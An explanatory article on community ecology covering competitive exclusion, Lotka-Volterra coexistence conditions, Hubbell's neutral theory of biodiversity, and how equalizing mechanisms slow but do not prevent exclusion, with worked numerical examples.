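# Neutral Theory and Equalizing Mechanisms: What Delays Competitive Exclusion and What Prevents It

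## What are competitive exclusion, fitness differences and niche differences?

Neutral theory and equalizing mechanisms are ideas from community ecology, the study of how species living in one place affect one another. Both address the old puzzle of why many communities hold a large number of similar species that live on much the same resources, without one species taking over. Possible explanations include stabilizing mechanisms, which make a species limit itself more than it limits its competitors, so that each species does better when it is rare, and equalizing mechanisms, which shrink the advantage that one competitor has over another. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory is the extreme case of equality, in which every individual has the same prospects, whatever its species, and chance determines the rest. The vocabulary for these ideas comes from the study of competition between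 two species.

### The competitive exclusion principle

Competitive exclusion is the loss of one competitor because another does better on the resources they share. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause produced it in test tubes in the 1930s. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary, he grew three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a medium that contained bacteria and yeast. Each species reached a stable population size when grown alone. *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia*, which also fed mainly on the floating bacteria, but persisted with *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

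A generation later, Hardin (1960) gave the general rule its best-known wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." The rule concerns two populations that do not interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, meaning that they make their living in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin argued that one population always does have such an edge, because no two things in the real world are exactly equal.

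Hardin explained competitive exclusion with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each account. The confiscations represent a habitat's limited food and shelter, and the interest rates represent how efficiently each species produces offspring. The depositor with the higher rate eventually owns everything, and Hardin, quoting his 1959 book, held that this happens however small the difference between the rates.

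The bank example also shows roughly how long "eventually" can be. Proportional confiscation leaves the ratio between the two accounts unchanged, so only the interest changes it, by about one part in ten thousand a year if the bank pays yearly. If the accounts start equal, the favored one takes roughly 23,500 years to become ten times as large as the other.

Many ecologists call the competitive exclusion principle "Gause's principle", but Hardin thought the name was wrong. Gause had credited the mathematical theory to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, and the American naturalist Joseph Grinnell had already written in 1904 that two species with much the same food habits would not stay evenly balanced for long.

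Hardin also held that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. When two apparently identical species coexist, its adherents conclude that they have overlooked some difference and look for it. He accepted this circularity and compared the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger system. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a short piece in *Science* a few months later, objected that such a "trite maxim" might lead people to neglect important evidence. The objection is fair if the principle requires only that coexisting species differ, because any two species differ in something. The principle excludes very little until someone specifies how much they must differ, and in what.

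Some theorists have tried to make competitive exclusion more exact by counting resources. Simha et al. (2022) describe a line of theory in which the number of persisting species should match the number of resources available to them. When species share a single resource, the one that can persist at the lowest level of that resource wins, according to the ecologist David Tilman's rule. But Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, pointed out that the proofs for larger numbers of resources all assumed growth rates that increase linearly with the supply of resources, and they built a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources.

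Exclusion has two requirements that Hardin's wording does not separate. The competitors must need the same resources, and one of them must be better at getting or using those resources. Carmel, Suprunenko and colleagues observe in *Using exclusion rate to unify niche and neutral perspectives on coexistence* that the classical literature concentrated on shared needs and largely ignored unequal ability. Measuring either one requires a model.

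### The Lotka-Volterra equations

The standard model of two competitors comes from Lotka and Volterra, who, as Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence*, recounted, arrived at similar equations independently. In the form that Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, use, the equations are

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1 \left(1 - a_{11}N_1 - a_{12}N_2\right)$$

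$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2 \left(1 - a_{21}N_1 - a_{22}N_2\right)$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the abundances of the two species, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their growth rates without crowding. Each coefficient $a$ is the fraction of a species' growth that one additional individual takes away. The first subscript is the species whose growth is reduced, and the second is the species that reduces it. So $a_{11}$ is the effect of species 1 on itself, and $a_{21}$ is the effect of species 1 on species 2.

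If $a_{11}$ is 0.001, each individual of species 1 lowers its own species' per-capita growth rate by a thousandth of its maximum, so the species living alone stops growing at $1/a_{11}$, or 1,000 individuals. If $a_{21}$ is 0.0005, each individual of species 1 reduces the growth of species 2 by only half as much, and species 1 stops growing before it can push species 2 into decline. If $a_{21}$ is 0.002, species 2 starts to shrink while species 1 is still growing. Whether species 1 can push species 2 into decline therefore depends on whether $a_{21}$ is larger than $a_{11}$, and the effect of species 2 on species 1 depends in the same way on $a_{12}$ and $a_{22}$.

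The growth rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ do not enter these comparisons. They affect how fast the populations change, but a species that multiplies faster can still be excluded. For example, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* under their conditions, while *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste products that build up in a crowded tube.

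### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

Two numbers condense the four coefficients. Niche overlap, written $\rho$, measures how strongly two species limit each other compared with how strongly each limits itself:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{a_{12}\,a_{21}}{a_{11}\,a_{22}}}$$

The numerator contains the effects between the species, and the denominator contains the effects of each species on itself. The overlap $\rho$ is 0 when the species do not affect each other and 1 when the effects between species are, taken together, as strong as the effects within species. The niche difference is $1-\rho$.

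The fitness ratio compares how well the two species do overall:

$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} = \sqrt{\frac{a_{21}\,a_{22}}{a_{12}\,a_{11}}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two coefficients that describe harm to species 2, and the denominator multiplies the two that describe harm to species 1. A ratio above 1 therefore means that species 2 is more sensitive to crowding overall, so species 1 is fitter. "Fitness" here describes a whole species in a given place, not the vigor of individual organisms. *A niche for neutrality* (Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine, 2007) explains that the fitness difference predicts the winner when no stabilizing mechanism operates.

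A model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur, in which animals eat a range of foods, shows the biology behind the fitness ratio and niche overlap. Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* derives a species' fitness in this model from the total food an individual could harvest if food stocks were at their natural maximum. Fitness is the difference between that harvest and what the individual needs to replace itself, divided by how sensitively the species' growth responds to the food supply. Overlap depends on which foods the species eat. Two species can eat equally well on average and still have low overlap if one lives mostly on foods the other barely touches. If one species instead harvests every food at twice the other's rate, the overlap stays at 1 and only the fitness ratio changes.

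### Growth when rare and the coexistence condition

Ecologists test for lasting coexistence by asking what happens to each species when it is nearly gone. The invasion growth rate is the per-head growth of a species when it is rare and its competitor is at its usual abundance. For species 2 the calculation is short. Its own numbers are too small to matter, so $N_2$ counts as zero, and species 1 stands at $1/a_{11}$. Putting both values into the equation for species 2 gives

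$$r_2\left(1 - \frac{a_{21}}{a_{11}}\right)$$

which is positive whenever $a_{21}$ is smaller than $a_{11}$. Species 1 recovers from rarity, by the same reasoning, whenever $a_{12}$ is smaller than $a_{22}$. If both inequalities hold, neither species can push the other out.

It remains to express this in terms of overlap and fitness. From the definitions above, $a_{21}/a_{11}$ equals $\rho$ times $\kappa_1/\kappa_2$, and $a_{12}/a_{22}$ equals $\rho$ times $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$. Both products must stay below 1, which gives the coexistence condition:

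$$\rho < \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} < \frac{1}{\rho}$$

Chesson explains that a fitter species harms another only to the extent that their niches overlap. The less they overlap, the larger the fitness difference the weaker species can survive.

If niche overlap is 0.8, two species can coexist only if the ratio of the fitter species' fitness to the other's is below 1/0.8, or 1.25. If species 1 is fitter by a ratio of 1.2, $a_{21}/a_{11}$ is 0.96, so species 1 limits itself slightly more than it limits species 2, and both persist. At a ratio of 1.3, $a_{21}/a_{11}$ is 1.04, and species 1 excludes species 2.

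The same cases can also be written as yearly population multipliers, where a value above 1 means recovery and one below 1 means decline. *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world?*, by Schreiber, Levine and colleagues, uses a model of annual plants with the same coexistence condition. If a plant leaves $\lambda$ offspring when nothing competes with it, the multiplier for species 2 when rare is $\lambda$ divided by $1 + (a_{21}/a_{11})(\lambda - 1)$. The table assumes $\lambda = 10$.

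| Niche overlap | Fitness ratio | $a_{21}/a_{11}$ | Yearly multiplier of species 2 when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | Both species persist |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.04 | 0.97 | Species 2 disappears |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | Species 2 disappears, slowly |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Neither recovery nor decline |

The bottom two rows show complete overlap, where $\rho$ is 1. Stable coexistence would then require a fitness ratio both greater than 1 and less than 1, which is impossible. In the equations, two species with exactly equal fitness do not exclude each other, but neither tends to recover when it becomes rare. Chesson notes that their abundances can rest at any point along a line of possible mixtures and stay wherever a disturbance leaves them.

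Species can still meet the condition for coexistence when their overlap is just short of complete. An overlap of 0.99, for example, allows a fitness ratio of up to about 1.01. But Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, list among the conclusions that people wrongly or too hastily draw from the theory the idea that species can be as similar as one likes and still coexist stably. One reason for caution is that overlap and the fitness ratio rarely change separately in nature. Song and colleagues examined models that represent resources explicitly and found that a change in overlap almost always shifts the fitness ratio too, sometimes by enough to undo the benefit of lower overlap. Suppose a change in diet lowers the overlap from 0.9 to 0.8, which raises the limit on the fitness ratio from 1.11 to 1.25. If the same change raises the fitness ratio from 1.05 to 1.3,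 the pair moves from coexistence to exclusion, although their niches now differ more.

The condition also applies only to two species. With three or more, Song and colleagues note, a community may lose species even if each can recover from rarity, because one species' return can cause the loss of another. Some communities also persist even though one of their members could not return if it were lost.

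### Whole individuals and chance

The Lotka-Volterra equations treat abundance as a smooth quantity, so a species can fall to a thousandth of an individual and recover. Real populations consist of whole individuals, and chance affects when each one dies and how many offspring it leaves. Schreiber and colleagues include this randomness by drawing each plant's number of offspring at random around the expected value. In a large community the random variations nearly cancel, and abundances stay close to the smooth curves for a long time. But in any finite community every species eventually dies out, including those that would persist forever under the equations.

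Chance harms a species most when it is rare. In the smooth equations, the species in the top row of the table, with its multiplier of 1.04, is certain to recover. Under random draws of this kind, however, a single plant with an average of 1.04 surviving offspring leaves none about 35 percent of the time, and its line of descent dies out while still rare about 93 percent of the time. A group of ten such plants dies out this way almost half the time.

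Chance may also decide which competitor loses. Hardin described the work of Thomas Park, who for more than a decade kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some fixed conditions the winner varied, and Hardin did not think the reason was clear. One possible explanation is accidents of birth and death in small populations. Another is a niche overlap greater than 1, which the competition coefficients allow, combined with a fitness ratio between the overlap and its inverse. Each species then harms the other more than itself, so neither can increase when rare, and the species that gets ahead early excludes the other.

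If two species have exactly equal fitness and their niches overlap completely, neither has an advantage at any abundance. Their relative abundances change only by chance until one species disappears, a process ecologists call ecological drift.

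## How does Hubbell's neutral theory explain many species without niches?

In Hubbell's neutral theory, new species arise at a low rate while others dwindle to extinction by chance, and the number of species settles where gains and losses balance. This explains how a forest can hold hundreds of tree species without niche differences. If no new species arose, drift would eventually leave only one. The theory gives rare species no tendency to recover.

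### Islands, genes and tropical trees

In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson published *The Theory of Island Biogeography*, which explained the number of species on an island by arrivals from the mainland and extinctions on the island. As an island fills up, fewer of the arriving species are new to it and more species are there to die out, so the number levels off. An island far from the mainland receives fewer arrivals and levels off at a lower number. Azaele, Suweis and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics of Ecological Systems*, point out that this model was neutral before ecologists used the word, because it treats all species as identical. But the model tracked only the number of species, so it could not predict which would be common and which rare. A few years later Hal Caswell modeled abundances directly, with species that did not interact and came and went by random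 migration, but his model did not match the patterns in real ecosystems.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had argued that chance alone, rather than natural selection, could explain much of the variation in DNA and proteins. Kopp's *Speciation and the neutral theory of biodiversity* describes Hubbell's theory as building on both Kimura's work and the island model. In Hubbell's theory, species take the place of gene variants, and the origin of a species takes the place of a mutation. Because his theory has the same structure as Kimura's, ecologists could borrow formulas that geneticists had already worked out.

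Hubbell developed these ideas by studying tropical trees. In 1979 he used a simple model of random immigration and extinction to account for the mix of common and rare species in a dry forest in Costa Rica. In 1986 he and Robin Foster argued, from the rainforest of Barro Colorado Island in Panama, that chance and history shape such forests alongside the biology of the trees. Hubbell (2001) presented the full theory in *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography*, which added the origin of species to the island model and applied equality to individuals instead of species.

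### Equal individuals in a full community

Hubbell used "biodiversity" to mean the number of species in a place and how common or rare each one is. His theory covers only species at the same level of the food chain that compete for the same resources, such as the trees of a forest or the corals of a reef.

The theory assumes that every individual, whatever its species, has the same chances of dying, reproducing, dispersing and giving rise to a new species. Trees still compete, and they may differ in height or leaf shape as long as the differences do not add up to different chances. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, this assumption corresponds to all the competition coefficients being equal, so that niche overlap and the fitness ratio are both 1 for every pair of species.

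Under a weaker kind of equality than Hubbell's, species are interchangeable but individuals need not be equal. For example, if parasites build up on whichever tree species is common, all species follow the same rule, but a tree of a rare species has better prospects than a tree of a common one. Azaele and colleagues call such models symmetric but not neutral. The parasites are a stabilizing mechanism, which Hubbell rules out because under his assumption an individual's prospects cannot depend on how common its species is.

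Hubbell also assumed that the community is full, so a seedling can establish itself only where a tree has died, and each death makes room for exactly one. Ecologists call this the zero-sum assumption, because a species can gain an individual only if another loses one. A neutral model does not strictly need this assumption, but it keeps the community size fixed and the mathematics manageable.

### One death at a time

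The model has two levels. The local community might be a forest plot of 1,000 trees. The metacommunity is the much larger region around it, which sends in immigrants. Most seeds fall near the parent tree, so immigrants fill only some of the gaps in the plot, and Hubbell wrote the probability that an immigrant fills a given gap as $m$. The plot changes in a repeated cycle:

1. One tree dies. Each of the 1,000 trees is equally likely to be the one.
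2. With probability $1-m$, an offspring of a surviving tree in the plot fills the gap. Each survivor is equally likely to be the parent.
3. With probability $m$, an immigrant fills the gap instead. Its species is a random draw from the metacommunity, so a species with 5 percent of the region's trees supplies, on average, 5 percent of the immigrants.

The metacommunity follows the same cycle, except that it has no outside source of immigrants and each newborn has a very small probability $\nu$ of being the first member of a new species. Hankin, in *Introducing untb, an R Package For Simulating Ecological Drift*, uses this regional version as the basic algorithm for computer simulation. The same algorithm can describe an island or a plot if we treat the speciation step as the arrival of an immigrant from the metacommunity.

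### Why drift alone leaves one species

Suppose the plot is isolated from the region ($m = 0$) and a species has 100 of the 1,000 trees. Each time a tree dies, the species loses a tree if the dead tree was its own and another species fills the gap, which has a probability of $\frac{100}{1000} \times \frac{900}{999}$, or about 9 percent. It gains a tree if another species loses one and it fills the gap, which has the same probability, $\frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{100}{999}$. The two probabilities are equal at any other abundance too. The species' abundance therefore stays constant on average, but changes randomly in any particular forest.

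A species' abundance drifts until it reaches either zero or all 1,000 trees. A species that reaches zero cannot return, because no tree in the plot can produce its seeds, and one that reaches 1,000 has no competitors left. Because a species' expected abundance never changes, its probability of eventually taking over the plot equals its present share, so the species with 100 trees has a one in ten chance.

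The same result follows from the trees' ancestry. Some trees leave many descendants and others none, so over time the living trees trace back to fewer and fewer of the original trees. Eventually they all descend from a single original tree and belong to its species. This takes longer in larger communities, and in a large forest it takes a very long time.

### How diversity persists anyway

Immigration keeps a plot from reaching this end. If a species has $n$ of the plot's $J$ trees and a share $p$ of the metacommunity, its expected change with each death is

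$$m\left(p - \frac{n}{J}\right)$$

If $m$ is 0.1, a species with 50 of the plot's 1,000 trees but only 1 percent of the region's trees loses about four trees, on average, over the next 1,000 deaths. A species with the same regional share that has vanished from the plot gains an immigrant tree about once every 1,000 deaths.

No tree in the plot does better because its species is rare, so these returns are not a stabilizing mechanism, though they might look like one to an ecologist who watched only the plot. Immigration moves each species' abundance in the plot toward its share of the region, but only as long as the species survives in the region.

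A species lost from the whole region does not return. Drift removes species slowly, because the region is so large, and speciation replaces them with different ones. When the region has few species, new ones arise faster than existing ones go extinct, so the number rises. When it has many, most have small populations and go extinct faster than new ones arise, so the number falls. The number of species therefore stays near a steady level while the species themselves keep changing.

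This balance does not protect any particular species from extinction. A new species starts as one individual, and about half of new species die out without ever reaching two. Only about one in 1,000 ever reaches 1,000 individuals. Under the Lotka-Volterra condition for coexistence, by contrast, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare.

### The fundamental biodiversity number

The size of the region and the speciation probability affect diversity only through their product. Hubbell called the resulting quantity the fundamental biodiversity number and defined it as

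$$\theta = 2 J_M \nu$$

where $J_M$ is the number of individuals in the metacommunity. Kopp notes that the exact expression varies with the details of the model. When individuals die one at a time, as in the cycle above, the factor of 2 drops out and $\theta$ is very nearly $J_M\nu$. It is then roughly the number of new species that arise while the region replaces all its individuals once. A region of 5 million trees in which one newborn in 100,000 starts a new species has a $\theta$ of 50. So does a region of 50 million trees in which one newborn in a million does.

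Suppose an ecologist identifies individuals from the region one by one. After $k$ individuals, the probability that the next one belongs to a species not yet seen is $\theta/(\theta+k)$. The reason again lies in ancestry. Tracing the next individual's ancestors back in time leads either to a shared ancestor with one of the $k$ individuals already identified, in which case it belongs to a known species, or first to the origin of a new species. The odds are $k$ to $\theta$. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of species in a sample of $J$ individuals:

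$$E[S] = \sum_{k=0}^{J-1} \frac{\theta}{\theta + k}$$

When $\theta$ is 50, the first individual sampled is certain to belong to a new species, and the second has a 50/51 chance of doing so. The probability falls to a third by the 101st individual and to just under 5 percent by the 1,000th. The probabilities for all 1,000 individuals add up to an expected total of about 153 species.

| Individuals in the sample | Expected species, $\theta = 5$ | Expected species, $\theta = 50$ |
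|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 153 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 266 |

Each tenfold increase in the sample beyond the first 1,000 trees adds a similar number of species, so the whole region of 5 million trees would hold only about 576.

The number of species in a sample is enough to make the best estimate of $\theta$. This follows from the Ewens sampling formula, which came from population genetics and gives the probability of any set of abundances under neutrality. Hankin applied the formula to marine animals collected from kelp holdfasts, the rootlike structures that anchor the seaweed, and estimated that $\theta$ lies between 26 and 37. The regional model has no other adjustable parameters, so once the species count fixes $\theta$, the model predicts, without further fitting, how individuals are divided among the species.

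### Common species and rare ones

In the metacommunity the prediction is the log-series, a distribution that the statistician Ronald Fisher had introduced in the 1940s to describe collections of insects. In a sample of $J$ individuals, the expected number of species with exactly $n$ individuals is close to

$$\frac{\theta x^n}{n}, \qquad x = \frac{J}{J+\theta}$$

In the sample of 1,000 individuals with $\theta$ at 50, $x$ is about 0.95. The formula gives 48 species with one individual, 23 with two, 14 with three, and fewer at each higher abundance. About 18 species have 15 or more individuals each and together make up half the sample. Many real communities also have a few common species and a long list of rare ones. A niche explanation would attribute each species' rarity to something it does badly, whereas in the neutral model all species have the same abilities, and a species is rare because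 it is new or has been unlucky.

Hubbell called the distribution of abundances in a local community the zero-sum multinomial. When $m$ is 1, the plot is a random sample of the region, so its abundances still follow the log-series. When $m$ is smaller, species that are rare in the plot die out there faster than immigrants can bring them back, while a few species become more common than they are in the region. On a graph that groups species into doubling classes of abundance, the curve then has a hump at intermediate abundances and a tail of rare species.

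The sampling formula also gives the strength of this effect, because an immigrant plays the same part in the plot as a new species does in the region. The same sum, with $m(J-1)/(1-m)$ in place of $\theta$, gives the number of immigrants from which the plot's trees descend. We can then treat those immigrants as a sample of the metacommunity. The table gives the results for a plot of 1,000 trees in a region where $\theta$ is 50.

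| Share of gaps filled by immigrants ($m$) | Immigrants from whom the trees descend | Expected species | Species with one tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 153 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 91 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 47 | 33 | 5 |

At the lowest immigration rate, the plot has about a fifth as many species as a random sample of the region would, but only about a tenth as many species with a single tree.

Estimating $\theta$ and $m$ from the abundances in a plot is less reliable than predicting abundances from $\theta$ and $m$. Hankin simulated communities that followed the neutral model exactly, with $\theta$ set to 50 and $m$ to 0.01, and then estimated both numbers from the simulated censuses. Even for communities of 10,000 individuals, the estimates averaged 40.9 for $\theta$ and 0.047 for $m$, so the method overstated immigration almost fivefold. The errors were worse in smaller communities, where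 many estimates of $m$ were close to 1. A fitted value of $m$ from a real forest is therefore weak evidence of how far seeds travel unless the census is very large.

### The trouble with new species

In Hubbell's model, each new species begins as a single individual, as if by one mutation. In nature, most species form over many generations as populations stop interbreeding. The nearest real equivalent to the model is when a plant acquires extra sets of chromosomes, which Kopp estimates accounts for 2 to 7 percent of speciation events in plants.

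The simplification implies that species arise oddly often and die out oddly fast. In the region of 5 million trees, 50 new species arise each time the forest replaces itself, and about 576 exist at once, so the average species lasts only about 12 tree lifetimes. The same problem appears with real data. According to Kopp, the model that best fits a 50-hectare plot of tropical forest predicts 25 new species every 100 years and an average species lifetime of about 1,100 years.

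Hubbell's book also included an alternative, random fission, in which an existing species splits into two at a random point. This gives species more realistic lifetimes but usually fits abundance data worse, sometimes much worse. In *Protracted speciation revitalizes the neutral theory of biodiversity*, Rosindell, Cornell and colleagues (2010) proposed counting a new lineage as a species only after a set number of generations. A lineage that dies out earlier counts as variation within its parent species. This removes most of the short-lived species and leaves the abundances of the others almost unchanged. The change is reasonable, but abundance data cannot confirm it, because the models with instant and protracted speciation differ only in species too rare for a census to find.

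Kopp reports that non-neutral models also produce the log-series if new species start as single individuals. A community's good fit to the log-series may therefore result from this assumption about speciation and provide no evidence about whether the species are equal.

### Approximation and null model

In Hubbell's theory, $\theta$ and the rate of dispersal determine how many species live in a place and how common each one is, from a small plot to a continent. The theory also predicts how the number of species grows with area, which is why he called it a unified theory of biodiversity and biogeography. Its best-known successes are fits to forest censuses. Scientific American's *Relative Abundance of 1,175 Plant Species within a Borneo Plot* shows the neutral formula matching a census of that size after two parameters are adjusted.

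Azaele and colleagues acknowledge that neutral theory describes observed patterns very well, but add that this does not make the communities neutral, since models with unequal species can produce similar patterns. According to Kopp's summary, critics also complain that the theory addresses only patterns, not the processes behind them, and that it is of little help to conservation.

Hubbell did not deny that species have different niches. He presented neutral theory as a step toward a theory that would combine drift with niche differences, and its defenders treat it similarly. Azaele and colleagues compare it with the ideal gas model, which ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them but predicts the behavior of thin gases very accurately. On this view, the neutral model is a first approximation. Some differences between species may cancel out or matter little at the scale of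 a whole forest, and the model's errors show where those differences matter.

Others use neutral theory as a null model, comparing real communities with what chance alone would produce to detect the effects of selection. Rosindell, Hubbell and Etienne, in *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography at Age Ten*, count this among its main uses. In an example that Hankin cites, tree diversity on newly isolated tropical islands fell faster than neutral theory predicted. This suggested that something besides drift, perhaps a change in the interactions between animals and plants, was removing species.

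Rosindell, Hubbell and colleagues (2012) argue in *The case for ecological neutral theory* that the theory cannot serve as an approximation and a null hypothesis at the same time. If the data reject a null hypothesis, that is evidence that something other than chance is at work. An approximation is already known to be false in detail, so a small error does no harm, even if it is statistically certain, when the prediction is close enough for the purpose. A biologist who treats a good fit as evidence that species are equal, but excuses a bad fit because the model is only approximate, makes the theory impossible to refute.

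## Why do equalizing mechanisms delay exclusion but not prevent it?

Neutral theory assumes that species are exactly equal, and drift still removes them one by one. Real competitors always differ somewhat, and equalizing mechanisms make them more nearly equal. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2000) divides a species' growth when rare into two terms. One compares its fitness with its competitor's, and the other measures what it gains from being rare. An equalizing mechanism shrinks the weaker species' disadvantage in the first term. Without the second term, that species still declines, however small its disadvantage.

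### The fitness term and the stabilizing term

The division follows from the Lotka-Volterra equations in a few lines. When species 2 is rare, it grows at $r_2(1 - a_{21}/a_{11})$, and $a_{21}/a_{11}$ equals $\rho\,\kappa_1/\kappa_2$. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$\frac{r_2}{\kappa_2}\Big[(\kappa_2 - \kappa_1) + (1-\rho)\,\kappa_1\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets, the fitness term, is negative whenever species 2 is less fit than species 1. The second, the stabilizing term, is the niche difference multiplied by the fitness of the species already there. It is positive when overlap is below 1 and zero when overlap is complete. The factor in front of the brackets is always positive, so it affects how fast species 2 grows or declines but not which of the two happens.

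Suppose overlap is 0.8 and species 1 and 2 have fitnesses of 1.2 and 1. The fitness term is −0.2 and the stabilizing term is 0.2 times 1.2, or 0.24. The sum is 0.04, so species 2 recovers from rarity. If the fitness of species 1 rises to 1.3, the terms become −0.3 and 0.26. The sum is then −0.04, so species 2 disappears.

The expression for species 1 is the same with the subscripts swapped. When overlap is complete, both stabilizing terms vanish, which leaves $\kappa_2 - \kappa_1$ for species 2 and $\kappa_1 - \kappa_2$ for species 1. These have equal size and opposite signs, so one species must decline when rare unless $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are exactly equal. If an equalizing mechanism cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.02, species 2 still declines, but about a tenth as fast. Chesson concluded that equalizing mechanisms without stabilization can "at best, slow competitive exclusion" (quoted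 in Norris-Tull 2020, *How ecosystems maintain diversity*). West and Shnerb, in *Quantitative Characteristics of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, similarly write that smaller fitness differences make competition less decisive.

Chesson later extended the division to communities of many species. Scaling each species' invasion growth rate by its sensitivity to competition makes the rates comparable. Stabilization is the average of the scaled rates over the whole community, and a species' fitness term is its own scaled rate minus that average, so the fitness terms add up to zero. If three species have fitness terms of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the average must exceed 0.2 for every species to recover from rarity. If the average is zero, the second and third species decline, and shrinking all three terms to a tenth of their size only slows their decline.

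The two versions use the same words for different quantities, as Song and colleagues emphasize. In the example with an overlap of 0.8 and fitnesses of 1.2 and 1, the many-species version gives species 2 a stabilizing term of 0.22 and a fitness term of −0.18, while the two-species version gave 0.24 and −0.2. Both pairs add up to 0.04. The choice of version therefore partly determines how much of a species' growth is attributed to each term, but it doesn't affect whether the species recovers. According to *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022), the two-species version applies only to models that behave much like the Lotka-Volterra equations.

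### Six pairs of annual plants

Adler and colleagues illustrated the division with a model of two annual plants, which live for one year and leave seeds for the next. If $\lambda_2$ is the number of offspring that a plant of species 2 leaves when nothing competes with it, next year's population is

$$N_{2,t+1} = \frac{\lambda_2 N_{2,t}}{1 + a_{22}N_{2,t} + a_{21}N_{1,t}}$$

The equation for species 1 has the same form. Species 1 living alone stops changing when the denominator of its equation equals $\lambda_1$, which happens at an abundance of $(\lambda_1 - 1)/a_{11}$. Putting that abundance into the equation for a rare species 2 gives its invasion growth rate as a yearly multiplier:

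$$\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} \times \frac{\lambda_1}{1 + (a_{21}/a_{11})(\lambda_1 - 1)}$$

Here the two factors are multiplied instead of added, so a factor has no effect when it equals 1. The first fraction is the fitness factor. The second is the stabilizing factor, which equals 1 when species 1 limits species 2 as strongly as it limits itself and rises as species 1's effect on species 2 weakens.

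The fitness factor is therefore the multiplier species 2 would have if neither species gained anything from being rare. Few ecologists can observe that situation directly, so Adler and colleagues suggest fitting a model like this one to field or experimental data, then setting the effects between species equal to the effects within species and calculating the resulting growth rates.

The table compares six pairs of species, A to F, by the growth of the weaker species, species 2, when it is rare. In every pair, each species has an effect of 1 on itself and the two have equal effects on each other.

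| Pair | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Effect of each species on the other | Fitness factor | Stabilizing factor | Yearly multiplier of species 2 when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| C | 10.2 | 9.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| D | 12.8 | 7.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| E | 11.9 | 8.1 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.70 | 1.16 |
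| F | 12.8 | 7.2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.71 | 0.96 |

Pair A is the neutral case, in which neither species recovers or declines except by chance. In pair B, the species are equally fit and slightly stabilized, and both recover from rarity. Pairs C and D have no stabilization and lose species 2, slowly in C and quickly in D. Pairs E and F have large fitness differences and strong stabilization, which outweighs the difference in E but falls just short in F.

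In both C and F, the weaker species declines by about 4 percent a year when rare. In C, the species are almost equal and nothing helps the rare one. In F, the stronger species leaves 78 percent more offspring, but stabilization cancels nearly all of that advantage. An ecologist who measured only the growth of the rare species could not tell the two pairs apart.

In C, species 2 declines by 4 percent a year at any abundance, because a plant of either species takes up the same amount of room. In F, species 2 declines much faster when it is common. If it starts at the abundance it would reach alone, and species 1 is as abundant as the remaining room allows, species 2 makes up about 42 percent of the plants and its yearly multiplier is 0.61. The multiplier rises toward 0.96 as species 2 becomes rarer. Adler and colleagues use this relationship between growth and relative abundance to identify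 stabilization. On a graph of growth against a species' share of the community, a steeper downward slope means stronger stabilization and a flat line means none.

Pairs C and F also respond differently when the weaker species improves. In pair C, raising $\lambda_2$ from 9.8 to 10.1 slows species 2's yearly decline from 4 percent to 1 percent. At 10.2 the species are exactly equal and drift determines which one survives, and at 10.3 species 1 declines instead. No value of $\lambda_2$ lets both species recover from rarity. In pair F, raising $\lambda_2$ by the same 0.3, from 7.2 to 7.5, is just enough to lift the multiplier above 1. Both species then persist at any value of $\lambda_2$ up to about 22, above which species 2 excludes species 1.

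### Trade-offs that equalize and trade-offs that stabilize

In a trade-off, a species that does well in one respect does badly in another. Ecologists often cite trade-offs to explain why no single species takes over, but Adler and colleagues point out that a trade-off can be either equalizing or stabilizing.

Their example of an equalizing mechanism is the trade-off between producing many seeds and producing seeds that are good at capturing space. It operates in the lottery model, in which species compete for each site that a dead adult leaves vacant, as if by drawing tickets. A plant's number of tickets is its seed count multiplied by each seed's ability to capture a site. Suppose one species makes 1,000 small seeds per plant and another makes 100 large seeds, each nine times as good at capturing a site. The first has 1,000 tickets per plant and the second has 900. Without the difference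 in seed quality, the second would have only 100, so the trade-off removes most of the gap.

But a plant of the second species has 900 tickets whether its species is common or rare, so the first species still wins slightly more than its share of vacant sites every year and eventually takes them all.

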